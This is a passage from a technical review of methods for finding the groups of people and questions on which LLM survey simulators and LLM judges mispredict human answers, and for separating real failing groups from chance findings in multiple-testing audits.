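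In the best version for the news sentences, about 37% of the clusters had a political makeup clearly different from the whole sample's, and 21% differed in education. Vitsakis and colleagues acknowledge that their results for average purity, which measures how uniform the clusters were in these labels, were inconclusive. Each embedding represents one person's reaction to one text, so the same person can appear in several clusters. An auditor looking for groups of people would have to decide how many of a person's reactions must fall in a cluster before that person counts as a member.

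### Value profiles

Sorensen and colleagues describe raters in words. A language model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a value profile, a short description of the values that could explain them, such as a high tolerance for offensive language. A second model, the decoder, learns to predict ratings from such descriptions. To form groups, the method takes 100 of these profiles at random as candidates and computes how badly each one predicts each person:

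$$L(p, v) = -\sum_i \log P(y_{pi} \mid x_i, v)$$

where $x_i$ is the text or question and $P(y_{pi} \mid x_i, v)$ is the probability that the decoder gives to the person's real rating when it reads profile $v$. The method then looks for the $k$ profiles $G$ that minimize

$$\sum_p \min_{v \in G} L(p, v)$$

Each person joins the group whose profile best predicts their ratings. Trying every set of profiles would take too long, so the search replaces one profile at a time with the best alternative until nothing changes. Because people are compared with the profiles rather than with each other, they don't need to have rated any of the same texts.

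The published results compare profile groups directly with demographic groups. On DICES, a collection of conversations with chatbots that 160 people rated for toxicity, two profile groups predicted new people's ratings better than grouping them by country, the best single demographic question. Four profile groups beat grouping by religiosity on a hate-speech dataset and grouping by political ideology on OpinionQA, which draws on Pew's surveys. In each case, there were no more profile groups than demographic groups.

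For someone looking for hidden camps, it matters more whether the groups were new. The DICES groups were new, since the four-group version cut across every demographic category almost evenly. That makes it the closest match in this evidence to the two-camp example. The OpinionQA groups were mostly familiar, with one made up almost entirely of conservatives and another mostly of liberals. An analyst who already knew people's party or ideology would have learned little from them about who belongs together. The demographic questions together also predicted OpinionQA answers better than individual value profiles did, although the profiles predicted better on the four other datasets with demographics. The comparison of groups used only one demographic question at a time, so it doesn't show that two or four profile groups would do better than several questions combined.

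The older evidence on annotation agrees with the evidence from DICES. Sorensen and colleagues cite Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) as finding that modeling people by group obscures the variation within groups, and a 2025 follow-up as finding that demographics may not correlate with subjective judgments of text at all. Politics seems to be the exception, which would make it harder for pollsters to find new groups in political surveys but would help those who already record party.

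### People who break from type

The two-camp argument shows that a simulator could miss people who don't fit their profile. There is also evidence that language models exaggerate how well profiles fit. *When Synthetic Users Fail* measures this as the share of the variation in answers that lies between groups:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\text{variance between groups}}{\text{total variance}}$$

$\eta^2$ is the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains. It would be 0 if conservatives and liberals had the same average answer, and 1 if every conservative gave one answer and every liberal another. On the General Social Survey, political views explain about 10% of the variation in real people's attitudes to men's and women's roles in the family, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explain about 1.5% among real people and up to 67% in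 the models. This is over-determination, meaning that a trait predicts the simulator's answers more strongly than it predicts real people's.

A simplified version of the question about family roles shows who pays for it. Suppose there are two equal parties and a yes/no question, with half of all people answering yes. An $\eta^2$ of 0.10 then means that 66% of each party take its usual side and 34% break with it. An $\eta^2$ of 0.65 means that only 10% break with it. If the simulator knows nothing but party and picks its exceptions at random, the errors are:

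| Simulator | People who follow their party | People who break with it | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| As varied as real people ($\eta^2 = 0.10$) | 34% | 66% | 45% |
| Over-determined ($\eta^2 = 0.65$) | 10% | 90% | 37% |

Over-determination therefore lowers the average error at the expense of the people who break with their party.

Suchecki and Florès find the same exaggeration in Europe with a much longer profile. In units of human variance, the profile produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the synthetic answers as in the real ones. They also measured how many independent directions the answers to their 15 questions varied in, using the participation ratio, which is

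$$\frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}$$

where the $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of the correlations between the questions. Fifteen unrelated questions would score 15. If they came in five unrelated sets of three, with the answers inside each set moving together perfectly, they would score 5. Real people scored 9.67, Gemini 2.5 Flash 5.03 and GPT-5-mini 5.31. Many of the ways in which people differ from one another are therefore faint or absent in the simulation, and some of these could be what sets a latent group apart.

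The models seem to rely on whichever trait sounds most like the question. When GPT-5-mini was asked whether the government should reduce income differences, how much the person valued equal treatment accounted for 67% of the predictable variation in its answers. Among real people, this value accounted for only 14%, and the country they lived in accounted for 36%. The model is therefore likely to misjudge someone who believes strongly in equal treatment but opposes redistribution. When Suchecki and Florès withheld the most influential traits, the model relied more on a few of the remaining ones. Asking the same simulated person repeatedly didn't reproduce the variety among real people either, since the variation between runs was only 12% of the human variation that the profile left unexplained.

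Political science offers a reason why real people's opinions are much less tightly linked to party and to one another than simulated ones. According to *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, most citizens form their opinions issue by issue, and consistent ideology is concentrated among those who follow politics closely. Simulated publics answer as if everyone followed politics closely. In the paper's tests, party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in simulated answers as in real ones, and opinions on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was the most extreme of the three models, although it answered all the questions in one call, unlike the other two.

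People who don't care about politics are one candidate for a badly simulated group. When Suchecki and Florès asked directly about interest in politics, 20.1% of the real respondents said they were not at all interested, compared with 0.1% of the synthetic ones. The profile made less difference to the synthetic answers than to the real ones, because nearly every synthetic respondent was "quite interested". Models can therefore miss people who differ from what their profile suggests, even without over-determination, by giving almost everyone the same answer.

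*Latent-Predisposition Personas* tries to restore the missing variety by giving each simulated person a level of political engagement and some stable departures from the party line. With consistency of answers held equal, its simulated publics came closest to the human correlations in all six combinations of model and survey. But it draws the departures at random, without using anyone's real answers. The number of simulated people who break with their party becomes more realistic, but they may not match the real people who do, so a search on individual errors could still find that those real people are badly predicted.

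None of these studies measured a simulator's error for a latent group. They show that simulators tie answers too closely to traits on average, which could arise from thousands of unrelated individual quirks that form no group. Part of the apparent departure from type is also inconsistent answering. Simulators also don't always exaggerate group differences. When the prompt included eight past answers and the full demographic record, the models that Wang and colleagues tested made groups look more alike than they are and even reversed some real differences in attitudes. The effect was strongest for religion and ethnic origin. The studies' designs differ in too many ways to explain why the results conflict. An analyst should measure $\eta^2$ for the simulator at hand before assuming which way it errs.

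### How many groups, and whether they are real

Every method here needs a number of groups, which researchers often choose for convenience. Belay and colleagues set it to the smallest number of people who labeled any text, preferring an odd number to avoid tied votes among the groups. This gave three groups for most of their datasets, regardless of how much opinions varied. Vitsakis and colleagues chose the number that maximized the silhouette score, which is high when people are much closer to their own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. On the news sentences, half of the 18 configurations gave exactly 19 clusters, perhaps only because the search stopped there.

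For latent class models, the usual guide is the Bayesian information criterion,

$$\text{BIC} = -2\log L + m \log n$$

where $L$ is the likelihood of the data, $n$ is the number of people and $m$ is the number of quantities the model had to estimate. The lowest value wins, so an extra class must improve the fit enough to pay for itself. It can be expensive. With 20 questions of five options each, three classes require 242 estimates and six require 485, which is a lot to ask of a survey of 1,000 people.

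Another way to choose the number of groups is to test how well they predict answers that weren't used to form them. Sorensen and colleagues compared two, four and eight groups this way. On DICES and OpinionQA, eight groups did about as well as giving everyone an individual profile, which suggests that a few groups capture most of the information in the profiles. On the hate-speech data and a collection of moral judgments, eight groups kept much less of that information. Either the method failed to find the right groups or there weren't a few big ones to find, and Sorensen and colleagues say they can't fully separate the two explanations. For a simulator audit, it seems best to choose the number by predicting human answers before looking at the simulator's errors, because choosing the number that produces the worst-looking group would bias the audit toward false alarms.

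Fitting the same model from a different random starting point can produce different groups, so the analyst should check separately that the groups are stable. One way is to refit the model on random subsets of people and count how often two people who shared a group still share one. The group numbers can't be compared directly, because group 1 in one run may be group 3 in the next. The analyst can also form the groups twice, using a different half of the questions each time. If the same people are placed together both times, the group is unlikely to depend on a few oddly worded questions.

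A stable cluster can still be an artifact, because a model built to find groups will return them even if people differ only by degree. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes a dispute among political scientists over this problem. One team used a mixture model and concluded that most apparent moderates hold centrist positions on individual issues. Another team showed that the mixture model had produced this result, and argued that most American voters instead hold a mix of strong left-wing and right-wing opinions.

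The dispute matters for simulators because voters with the same average answer can be predicted with very different accuracy. One voter might answer 4 to two questions on a seven-point scale, while another answers 1 and 7. Both average 4, but a simulator that predicts 4 for every answer is exactly right about the first voter and wrong by three points on each question about the second. If a model puts both voters in a class called "moderates", the average error for that class is 1.5 points, which is wrong for both of them.

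The names given to groups can be similarly misleading. In the value-profile method, a group's description is one member's profile, chosen because it predicts the other members' ratings fairly well. Those members may share only part of it, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that several different values can explain the same ratings, so the model may pick one arbitrarily. On DICES, the two groups differ mainly in how readily they call something toxic. This helps identify whose ratings a simulator gets wrong, but people with a low threshold for offense don't necessarily know one another, want the same things or accept the same spokesperson. Only an opinion-based group has members who identify with it, and researchers can find out whether people do by asking them.

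## Groups of questions on which simulators fail

A simulator can fail on particular kinds of questions as well as particular kinds of people. For example, it may predict party loyalty well for almost everyone but taste in jokes for almost no one. It may also fail only for certain people on certain questions. For example, it may predict devout people's answers well on most subjects, and most people's opinions about divorce, but not devout people's opinions about divorce. Averaging over people or questions hides most of such a failure.

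### A bad row, a bad column and a bad block

In this invented example, six people rate six policies from 0 to 100. The table gives the size of the simulator's error on each rating.

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 | Policy 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 33.3 |
| Ben | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 13.3 |
| Cara | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 13.3 |
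| Dan | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 13.3 |
| Eve | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 55 | 55 | 28.3 |
| Finn | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 55 | 55 | 28.3 |
| Average | 33.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 28.3 | 28.3 | 21.7 |

Ann's ratings form a bad row, because the simulator is off by at least 30 points on every one of them. The ratings of policy 1 form a bad column for the same reason. Eve's and Finn's ratings of policies 5 and 6 form a bad block. The simulator is off by 55 points on each of those four ratings, but it predicts Eve's and Finn's other ratings exactly as well as it predicts Ben's.

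Ranking people by average error puts Ann first, and ranking policies puts Policy 1 first, although the largest errors are all in the block. Averaging dilutes a block's errors even more in a real survey, where the block usually fills less of the table. If a block covers a share $s$ of the people and a share $t$ of the questions, and adds $b$ to the error there, it adds $tb$ to the average for its people and $sb$ to the average for its questions. For example, if a block adds 45 points and covers a tenth of the people and a tenth of the questions, both averages rise by 4.5 points and the overall average rises by 0.45 points.

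Subtracting the row and column averages removes errors that belong to a whole row or column:

$$d_{pi} = e_{pi} - \bar{e}_{p} - \bar{e}_{i} + \bar{e}$$

Here $e_{pi}$ is the error for person $p$ on question $i$, $\bar{e}_p$ and $\bar{e}_i$ are the row and column averages, and $\bar{e}$ is the overall average, which is added back because subtracting the other two removes it twice. Eve's rating of Policy 5 gives $55 - 28.3 - 28.3 + 21.7 = 20$, as do the other three cells of the block. Cells that share a row or a column with the block get −10, because the block raised the averages we subtracted, not because the simulator did well there. All the rest get 5, including Ann's rating of Policy 1. In general the block keeps $(1-s)(1-t)b$ of its extra error, or 81% if it covers a tenth of the people and a tenth of the questions. The analyst should still read the row and column averages, because Ann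 and Policy 1 no longer stand out after the subtraction.

Subtraction is cruder when each prediction is simply right or wrong, since an error rate can't go below 0 or above 1. Test designers have a model for such data, the Rasch model, in which the probability that person $m$ gets item $n$ right is

$$P(y_{mn} = 1) = \sigma(\theta_m - b_n)$$

where $\theta_m$ is the person's ability, $b_n$ is the item's difficulty and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. An analyst could fit it to a simulator's hits and misses, so that $\theta_m$ becomes how predictable a person is and $b_n$ how hard a question is to simulate, and then look at what remains. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) takes a related approach, comparing the difficulty that remains after a psychometric fit for human annotators with what remains for language-model judges.

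### Co-clustering

In a real table the members of a block are scattered, and noise partly covers them. Co-clustering looks for them by grouping the people and the questions at the same time. A common version chooses both groupings to minimize

$$\sum_{p,i} \left(d_{pi} - \mu_{R(p)\,C(i)}\right)^2$$

where $R(p)$ is the person's group, $C(i)$ is the question's group, and $\mu$ is the average value where those two groups meet. The algorithm starts from random groups. It moves each person to the group that fits best while the questions stay put, then moves each question while the people stay put, and repeats until nothing changes. In the example, two groups on each side are enough, with Eve and Finn apart from the other people and policies 5 and 6 apart from the other policies. The sum is then zero.

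Clustering people by their whole rows would also have found Eve and Finn. But if the simulator fails on 5 questions out of 100, noise on the other 95 can easily hide what the badly predicted people share. Co-clustering reduces this noise by comparing people on averages over groups of questions.

No published study appears to have co-clustered a simulator's errors, so applying the method to them is an adaptation. *Beyond Local Independence* (2026) co-clusters human answers, grouping both the 1,511 respondents and the 144 items in a pilot survey of the American National Election Studies. It finds three classes of people and either 7 or 16 sets of questions, depending on how fine a division the analyst requests. With the coarser division, an auditor could compute a simulator's error in each of the 21 combinations of class and set. These combinations might miss a block of errors that cuts across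 them, but they have the advantage of being formed without using the errors.

Co-clustering returns blocks even from pure noise, so an auditor could borrow a check from *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026). That paper fitted a Rasch-type model to people's answers about their digital skills, generated 100 artificial datasets from the model, and found more remaining structure in the real answers than in the artificial ones. Like any slice, a block also needs a rule for assigning new people to it, based on recorded attributes or earlier answers, and a rule for assigning new questions, based on their wording.

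There is plenty of error for such a search to examine. The Twin-2K-500 twins recovered far more of people's stable reactions to policy questions than to others. Inconsistent answering doesn't explain the difference, because Ahn and colleagues found that stable reactions accounted for similar shares of the variance in deviations, 55.7% for policy questions and 49.7% for the rest. But their example of such reactions, liking jazz and disliking cilantro more than most people do, may be a quirk of one person. Errors on quirks like that would fill the table without forming blocks.

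### Questions about Taiwan's politics

*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how simulation accuracy varies by question, using a telephone survey of 1,206 people conducted after Taiwan's 2024 elections. Three freely downloadable models received each respondent's demographics and answers to 28 questions, plus the percentages of the population giving each answer, and predicted the respondent's answers to 14 other questions. (Despite the method's name, both sets of questions come from the same survey.) The best model predicted the exact answer 52.1% of the time, compared with 46.6% for always choosing the most common answer.

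Ku and colleagues also trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on the real answers of about 960 other respondents. The table lists seven of their thirteen topics, with the models' average accuracy.

| Question | Options | Language models (%) | Random forest (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which party best improves welfare | 5 | 67.2 | 66.3 | −0.9 |
| How well the government handled COVID-19 | 4 | 62.7 | 65.8 | 3.1 |
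| Whether relations with China are improving | 3 | 58.6 | 70.5 | 11.9 |
| Economic outlook for next year | 5 | 44.4 | 51.6 | 7.2 |
| Liking for the Democratic Progressive Party | 11 | 29.5 | 40.8 | 11.3 |
| Liking for Hou Yu-ih, a presidential candidate | 11 | 24.7 | 33.4 | 8.7 |
| Independence from China or unification with it | 11 | 23.3 | 56.1 | 32.8 |

Accuracy ranges from 67% on a partisan question to 23% on sovereignty. Ku and colleagues attribute the differences to how closely party loyalty determines people's answers, since the models can predict such answers from the respondent's party. Part of the difference, however, arises because the three lowest-scoring questions have 11 options, and an exact match is harder with 11 options than with 4.

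The gap between the models and the random forest is a fairer measure, because the forest had the same answer options. The sovereignty question still has by far the largest gap. The question about whether relations with China are improving looked like a success at 58.6%, but it has the second-largest gap, just above the question about the governing party. The models may therefore be particularly bad at questions about China, though two questions are weak evidence for a group.

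One possible cause is that safety training makes models evasive about sovereignty. Ku and colleagues tested this by removing the models' tendency to refuse requests. Gemma 3's accuracy on the question rose from 12.0% to 18.5%, but gpt-oss's fell from 28.2% to 18.6%, so evasiveness can't be the general explanation.

### Divided questions and religious groups

*SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) is broader, testing 45 models on 20 datasets that range from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas. Each model predicts what percentage of a group chose each option. The score compares the model's error with a baseline's, much as da Silva and colleagues' score does, but here the baseline is a guess that spreads answers evenly across the options. A model no better than that guess scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100.

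The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Much newer models exist now, so the differences between questions are more informative than the overall score. Models did best on stated opinions and self-descriptions, and worse on choices such as gambles. On questions measuring manipulativeness, belief in conspiracies and the funniness of jokes, even the best models often did worse than predicting an even spread of answers.

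Hu and colleagues then compared 13 base models, trained only to continue text, with versions instruction-tuned to act as assistants. They sorted questions by how divided people were, using normalized entropy, which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when answers are spread evenly. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions with consensus. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew, reaching zero at an entropy of about 0.8, which is a 76 to 24 split on a yes/no question. On more divided questions, tuning made the models worse. The correlation between entropy and benefit was −0.942, but this seems to describe averages over bins of questions, so single questions will follow the trend less closely.

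This is likely because tuning rewards the model for finding one good answer, so it puts too much weight on a single option. That helps when people agree, but pollsters usually ask about things people disagree on.

Too much competence can similarly make a simulator less accurate. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) had language models pose as school students to estimate how hard mathematics questions are. Models that were worse at mathematics gave better estimates, probably because stronger models struggle to make the mistakes real students make.

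Hu and colleagues also compared how well models predict a particular group's answers and the whole population's answers to the same questions. Because the questions stay the same, their general difficulty can't explain the change in scores. Scores fell by 9.91 points for groups defined by how religious they are, 4.97 for political groups and 1.24 for men and women. This is consistent with Rennard and Xypolopoulos's finding that models tend to drop religion when it is combined with another trait. Hu and colleagues picked the questions on which groups differ most, so the typical loss is probably smaller. They also averaged each loss over many questions, so the results don't show whether models predict religious people's answers poorly across all questions or only on some.

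### Persona prompts that change a few answers

Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, measured the effect of telling a model whom to simulate. Two small models answered 31 World Values Survey questions for more than 2,300 Americans, once with up to eight facts about the person and once with none. On average, the facts barely changed accuracy, which went from 37.0% to 36.6% for Llama-2-13B and from 39.1% to 39.8% for Qwen3-4B. Guessing would score 27.3%.

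Accuracy hardly changed on most questions but changed a lot on a few. Some of these changes were improvements. On confidence in the United Nations, for example, both models' answers matched exactly more often when the models had information about the person. The largest changes by group tended to be in small groups. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 33.6% to 39.5% for the four farm owners but changed by only 0.2 points for about 1,170 full-time workers. Chance could easily produce a six-point change for the farm owners, because four people answering 31 questions give at most 124 answers and each model answered only once.

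Taday Morocho and colleagues conclude that persona prompts can redistribute error even when the average error doesn't change. They report the changes by question and by group separately, so a reader can't tell whether the error on the most affected questions changed for every group or only for a few. One could search the data for blocks, using the change in error between the two prompts as the value in each cell, but someone would first have to repeat the runs to tell real shifts from chance.

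### Describing where judges depart from people

For a language-model judge, each column of the table is a pair of AI responses to compare. Most people rate only a tiny share of the pairs, so the table is nearly empty and co-clustering has little data to use. Grouping the pairs by their content is more practical.

Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, did this with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that rewrites a list of numbers as a few active features and then rebuilds the list from them. They took the difference between the embeddings of the two responses, $x = e_A - e_B$, and trained the network to minimize

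$$\lVert x - Wz \rVert^2$$

where $z$ holds 32 features, of which only about four may be active for a typical pair, and the columns of $W$ are the differences those features stand for. With so few allowed at once, each feature tends to capture one recurring difference, such as a refusal paired with an answer.

The features come without names, so GPT-5.1 read the five pairs on which each feature was strongest and wrote a description of it. A smaller model then read 100 other pairs and chose which response in each fitted the description better. A description passed if the smaller model's choices matched the feature more often than chance would explain. Eighteen of the 32 descriptions passed, compared with 4 for principal component analysis, an older method that does not limit how many features are active.

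Wedgwood and colleagues then estimated how much each feature raises a response's chance of winning, holding the difference in length constant. They compared the results for people and for three judges (GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) on 27,734 pairs. All three judges favored concrete and measurable advice over flexibility and uncertainty, while people leaned toward flexibility and uncertainty. The effect of fulfilling a harmful request, instead of refusing it, on a response's chance of winning was about six points lower with GPT-5.1 and Claude than with people. On legal questions from Reddit, GPT-5.1 was much less favorable than Reddit users to advice to file lawsuits or install surveillance equipment.

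The Reddit results should be interpreted cautiously. GPT-5.1 agreed with users on only about 30% of the pairs from the legal and academic forums, well below the 50% expected by chance. Users also gave high ratings to automated replies that point to outside resources. Their votes may therefore reward something other than the quality the judge assessed.

This method compares average preferences and doesn't search individual disagreements. If people and the judge each prefer the concrete response in half of 100 pairs, but in opposite halves, they disagree on every pair and the method shows no gap for concreteness. The features predict the judges' choices only modestly, with a ROC AUC between 0.61 and 0.66, where guessing would score 0.5. A network trained to predict the choices reached 0.81 to 0.84, but at most 6 of its 32 features had descriptions that passed.

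The sparse-autoencoder design comes from *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025), which applied it to human preferences. The paper distinguishes what a dataset can measure, which is how its paired responses differ, from what the annotators prefer. If no pair contains a refusal, nobody can learn from the data what people think of refusals. Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena, a public website for comparing chatbots, tend to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content. A judge that disagrees with those votes may be failing to predict people but still doing what its developer wants.

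Giving each annotator in one dataset separate weights on the subjective features also improved predictions of that person's choices. An auditor could adapt this to find blocks. The rows would be people who give a feature a positive weight when the judge gives it a negative one, and the columns would be pairs that differ on that feature.

### Predicting errors without naming a group

*AURA* (Zhang, Hung and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that a judge agrees with people on each comparison, but never names a group. The method starts with a few comparisons that people have checked and trains a small network to predict agreement from the embeddings of the two responses. It then adjusts each estimate using similar comparisons, has people check some of the uncertain ones, and repeats. Where it predicts that the judge is wrong, it reverses the judge's choice.

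On 2,949 coding comparisons, GPT-5.4 agreed with people 63.92% of the time. AURA raised this to 67.20% with about 101 human checks, removing only about a tenth of the disagreements. Four simpler methods all lowered agreement, even with 590 checks. With Qwen2.5-7B, a much weaker judge, AURA raised agreement on coding from 53.73% to 77.74%, although the result varied by almost 10 points between runs.

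A developer who wants better labels may need only these estimates. But a user can't learn from them what to avoid, and an auditor can't learn whose preferences the judge misses, because the method uses one human preference per comparison and no information about who gave it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may weigh style, accuracy and completeness differently, which makes it less clear which judgments are wrong. An auditor could describe the groups by fitting a decision tree or the sparse features to AURA's estimates, but the description would explain the estimates and would need checking against real disagreements.

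### When people read a question differently

Suppose a survey asks whether the government should do more to support families. Sixty percent of people think of money for parents, and 90% of them say yes. The others think of promoting marriage, and 20% of them say yes. The simulator assumes that everyone means money and always predicts yes, so it is wrong for 38% of people. Whether it could have done better depends on whether people keep to one reading. (The table treats a person's two answers as independent, apart from the reading.)

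| | Simulator's error | Lowest possible error | People who repeat their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each person keeps the same reading | 38% | 14% | 76% |
| Each person picks a reading afresh every time | 38% | 38% | 53% |

If people choose a reading afresh each time they are asked, the whole error on individuals comes from the question, and no simulator can reduce it. If they keep the same reading, the error is 10% for those who think of money and 80% for those who think of marriage, so the failure is a block. As with the two camps of opinion, the simulator can predict individuals' answers correctly only if its prompt shows which group they belong to. Without that information, it could still predict that 62% of people say yes instead of 100%. The question is poor in either case, because a politician couldn't tell what the 62% want even from a perfect survey.

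Taiwan's sovereignty question may be a real example. Ku and colleagues suggest that the models fail on it mainly because its 11-point scale compresses several attitudes into one number that is hard to predict. The random forest's 56.1% counts against this explanation, since it used the same scale and the same earlier answers from each respondent, including their views on how fast unification or independence should come. But the forest was also trained on other Taiwanese respondents' use of the scale, which the models had to infer from percentages. The survey has no retest, so how much of the remaining 44% is predictable is unknown.

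An auditor who suspects that people read a question in two different ways can write a clearer version for each reading and put both to new respondents. If the simulator predicts the answers to both versions well, its error on the original came from applying one reading to everyone. If it still fails on one of them, it mispredicts what people think, and better wording won't fix that.

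## Telling real failing groups from chance findings

A search for failing groups always returns a worst group, even when the simulator predicts everyone equally well. A spurious slice is a group whose high error comes from chance or from the search and does not recur in new data. The more groups a search compares, the more convincing its spurious slices look.

### What chance produces by itself

Suppose a survey of 1,000 respondents records 20 unrelated yes-or-no attributes, each of which splits people about evenly. Each respondent's score is the simulator's average error for that person. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the true average is 0.25 in every group, so any group that stands out does so by chance.

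There are 190 pairs of attributes and four combinations of answers to each pair, which makes 760 slices of about 250 people. Three attributes give 9,120 slices of about 125. By chance, the average error in a slice of $n$ people differs from the survey average with a standard deviation of

$$0.3\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} - \frac{1}{1000}}$$

or 0.016 for the larger slices and 0.025 for the smaller ones. The highest of 760 independent draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 9,120 about 3.8. Multiplying gives the last column of the table.

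| Attributes combined | Slices | People in each | Slices that pass a 5% test by chance | Expected gap of the worst slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 500 | 2 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 760 | 250 | 38 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 9,120 | 125 | 456 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 77,520 | 62 | 3,876 | 0.16 |

The last column treats the slices as independent. Real slices overlap (young churchgoers and young city people share half their members), which leaves fewer separate chances of an extreme result and makes the true figures somewhat lower. Even so, the worst three-attribute slice will have an error of nearly 0.35, against 0.25 for the whole survey. An analyst who tested that slice and forgot the other 9,119 would get a p-value below 0.0001. (The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the group is no different from the rest.)

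It doesn't take thousands of slices to cause trouble. Chung and colleagues point out that with just eight independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$$

The worst slice's gap will shrink on new data because the search selected it partly for its bad luck. In the example, its whole gap is luck, so we should expect a gap of zero among new respondents. If some groups really are worse, the gap shrinks only part of the way. Suppose that the true gaps vary between slices with a standard deviation of $\tau$, that chance adds noise with a standard deviation of $s$, and that both are roughly normal. The expected true gap is then

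$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2} \times \text{observed gap}$$

With three-attribute slices, $s$ is 0.025. If $\tau$ is also 0.025, the worst slice will show a gap of about 0.14 in the search and about 0.07 on new people, so the failure is real but about half as large as it first appeared.

### Testing the slice on people the search never saw

The simplest way to guard against chance findings is to split the respondents at random into a discovery set and a confirmation set before searching. The analyst searches the discovery set, writes down the rule that defines the worst slice, and measures the simulator's error on that slice in the confirmation set. An ordinary 5% test there gives a false alarm 5% of the time, whether the search compared 760 slices or nine million, because the search didn't use any errors from the confirmation set. If the analyst tests ten slices, the Bonferroni correction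 divides the 5% threshold by ten, so each slice must pass at 0.5% to keep the chance of any false alarm within 5%.

The guarantee holds only for a single test with everything fixed in advance, including the error score, any age cut-offs and, for a cluster, the procedure that assigns new people to it. An analyst who changes "under 45" to "under 40" after a slice fails the test, then tests again on the same data, is using the confirmation set to search, so the guarantee no longer applies.

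Siegl and colleagues split each dataset into four equal parts, for training the classifier, finding groups, testing those groups and evaluating the results. To test a group, they drew 1,000 random sets of people from the third part, each with the same size and the same balance of yes and no answers as the group. The p-value is the share of these random sets that score at least as badly as the group does. Matching the size matters because small sets often score badly by chance.

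### Repeating the whole search on shuffled errors

Splitting a survey of 1,000 leaves only 500 people to search. A permutation test uses all of them for both purposes:

1. Run the search on the real data and record the worst slice's score.
2. Shuffle the errors among the respondents, leaving each person's attributes as they are. Any link between attributes and error is now accidental.
3. Run the entire search again on the shuffled data and record its worst score.
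4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 1,000.

If $b$ of the $B$ shuffled searches find something at least as bad as the real search did, the p-value is

$$\frac{1 + b}{1 + B}$$

On the invented survey, the shuffled three-attribute searches would typically find a gap of nearly 0.10, so a gap of 0.10 in the real search would be unremarkable, but 0.15 would be strong evidence of a real failing group. The test allows for overlap between slices because the shuffled searches contain the same overlapping slices as the real one. Rennard and Xypolopoulos similarly used artificial cases to learn how often a single trait would win by chance.

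Each search on shuffled errors must repeat every choice that depended on the errors in the original search. With error-aware clustering, for example, the analyst has to refit the clusters after each shuffle. Shuffling errors among the finished clusters would compare a cluster fitted to the simulator's actual errors with clusters that were not fitted to the shuffled ones.

The test guarantees only that, if error is unrelated to the attributes, it will raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time. Suppose the simulator does badly with churchgoers everywhere, and the search returns "rural churchgoers". That slice will easily beat the results of the shuffled searches even if living in the country makes no difference, because shuffling also removes the effect of churchgoing. The test also doesn't correct the inflation in the observed gap, so the analyst still needs data from new people to estimate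 the gap's true size.

### Limiting the share of false flags

An auditor who expects several failing groups may accept a few false ones in exchange for missing fewer real ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged groups that don't really fail. It sorts $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most

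$$\frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

and flags the first $k$ groups. Suppose an auditor tests ten groups and the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012 and 0.018, with the rest above 0.05. The limits for those four are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so the procedure flags all four. Bonferroni would flag only the two below 0.005.

The procedure's 5% guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. Siegl and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli version, whose guarantee holds under any dependence but which divides every limit by $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{m}$. This divisor is 2.9 for ten groups and 9.7 for 9,120, so it makes the limits much stricter in an exhaustive search.

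The guarantee applies to the whole list of flags. If an auditor flags 40 groups and expects two to be false, but publishes only the two most surprising, both could easily be the false ones. False flags also occur together because groups overlap. One unrepresentative sample of young churchgoers can produce false flags for "young churchgoers", "young rural churchgoers" and a dozen similar groups, so one audit may contain no false flags and the next many.

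If no group fails, every flag is false, so the false discovery rate equals the chance of flagging any group, as *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) notes. In that case, Benjamini–Hochberg limits the chance of any false flag as strictly as Bonferroni does. In the paper's simulated audits of non-overlapping groups, an alternative to the standard t-test detected more of the true failures, and its advantage was larger when the data followed a skewed, exponential distribution. Absolute errors are often skewed, so audits of human-judgment simulators might benefit too. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) likewise applies Benjamini–Hochberg to a p-value for each group, and obtains those p-values without assuming a particular distribution of errors.

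### Bounds that hold for every group at once

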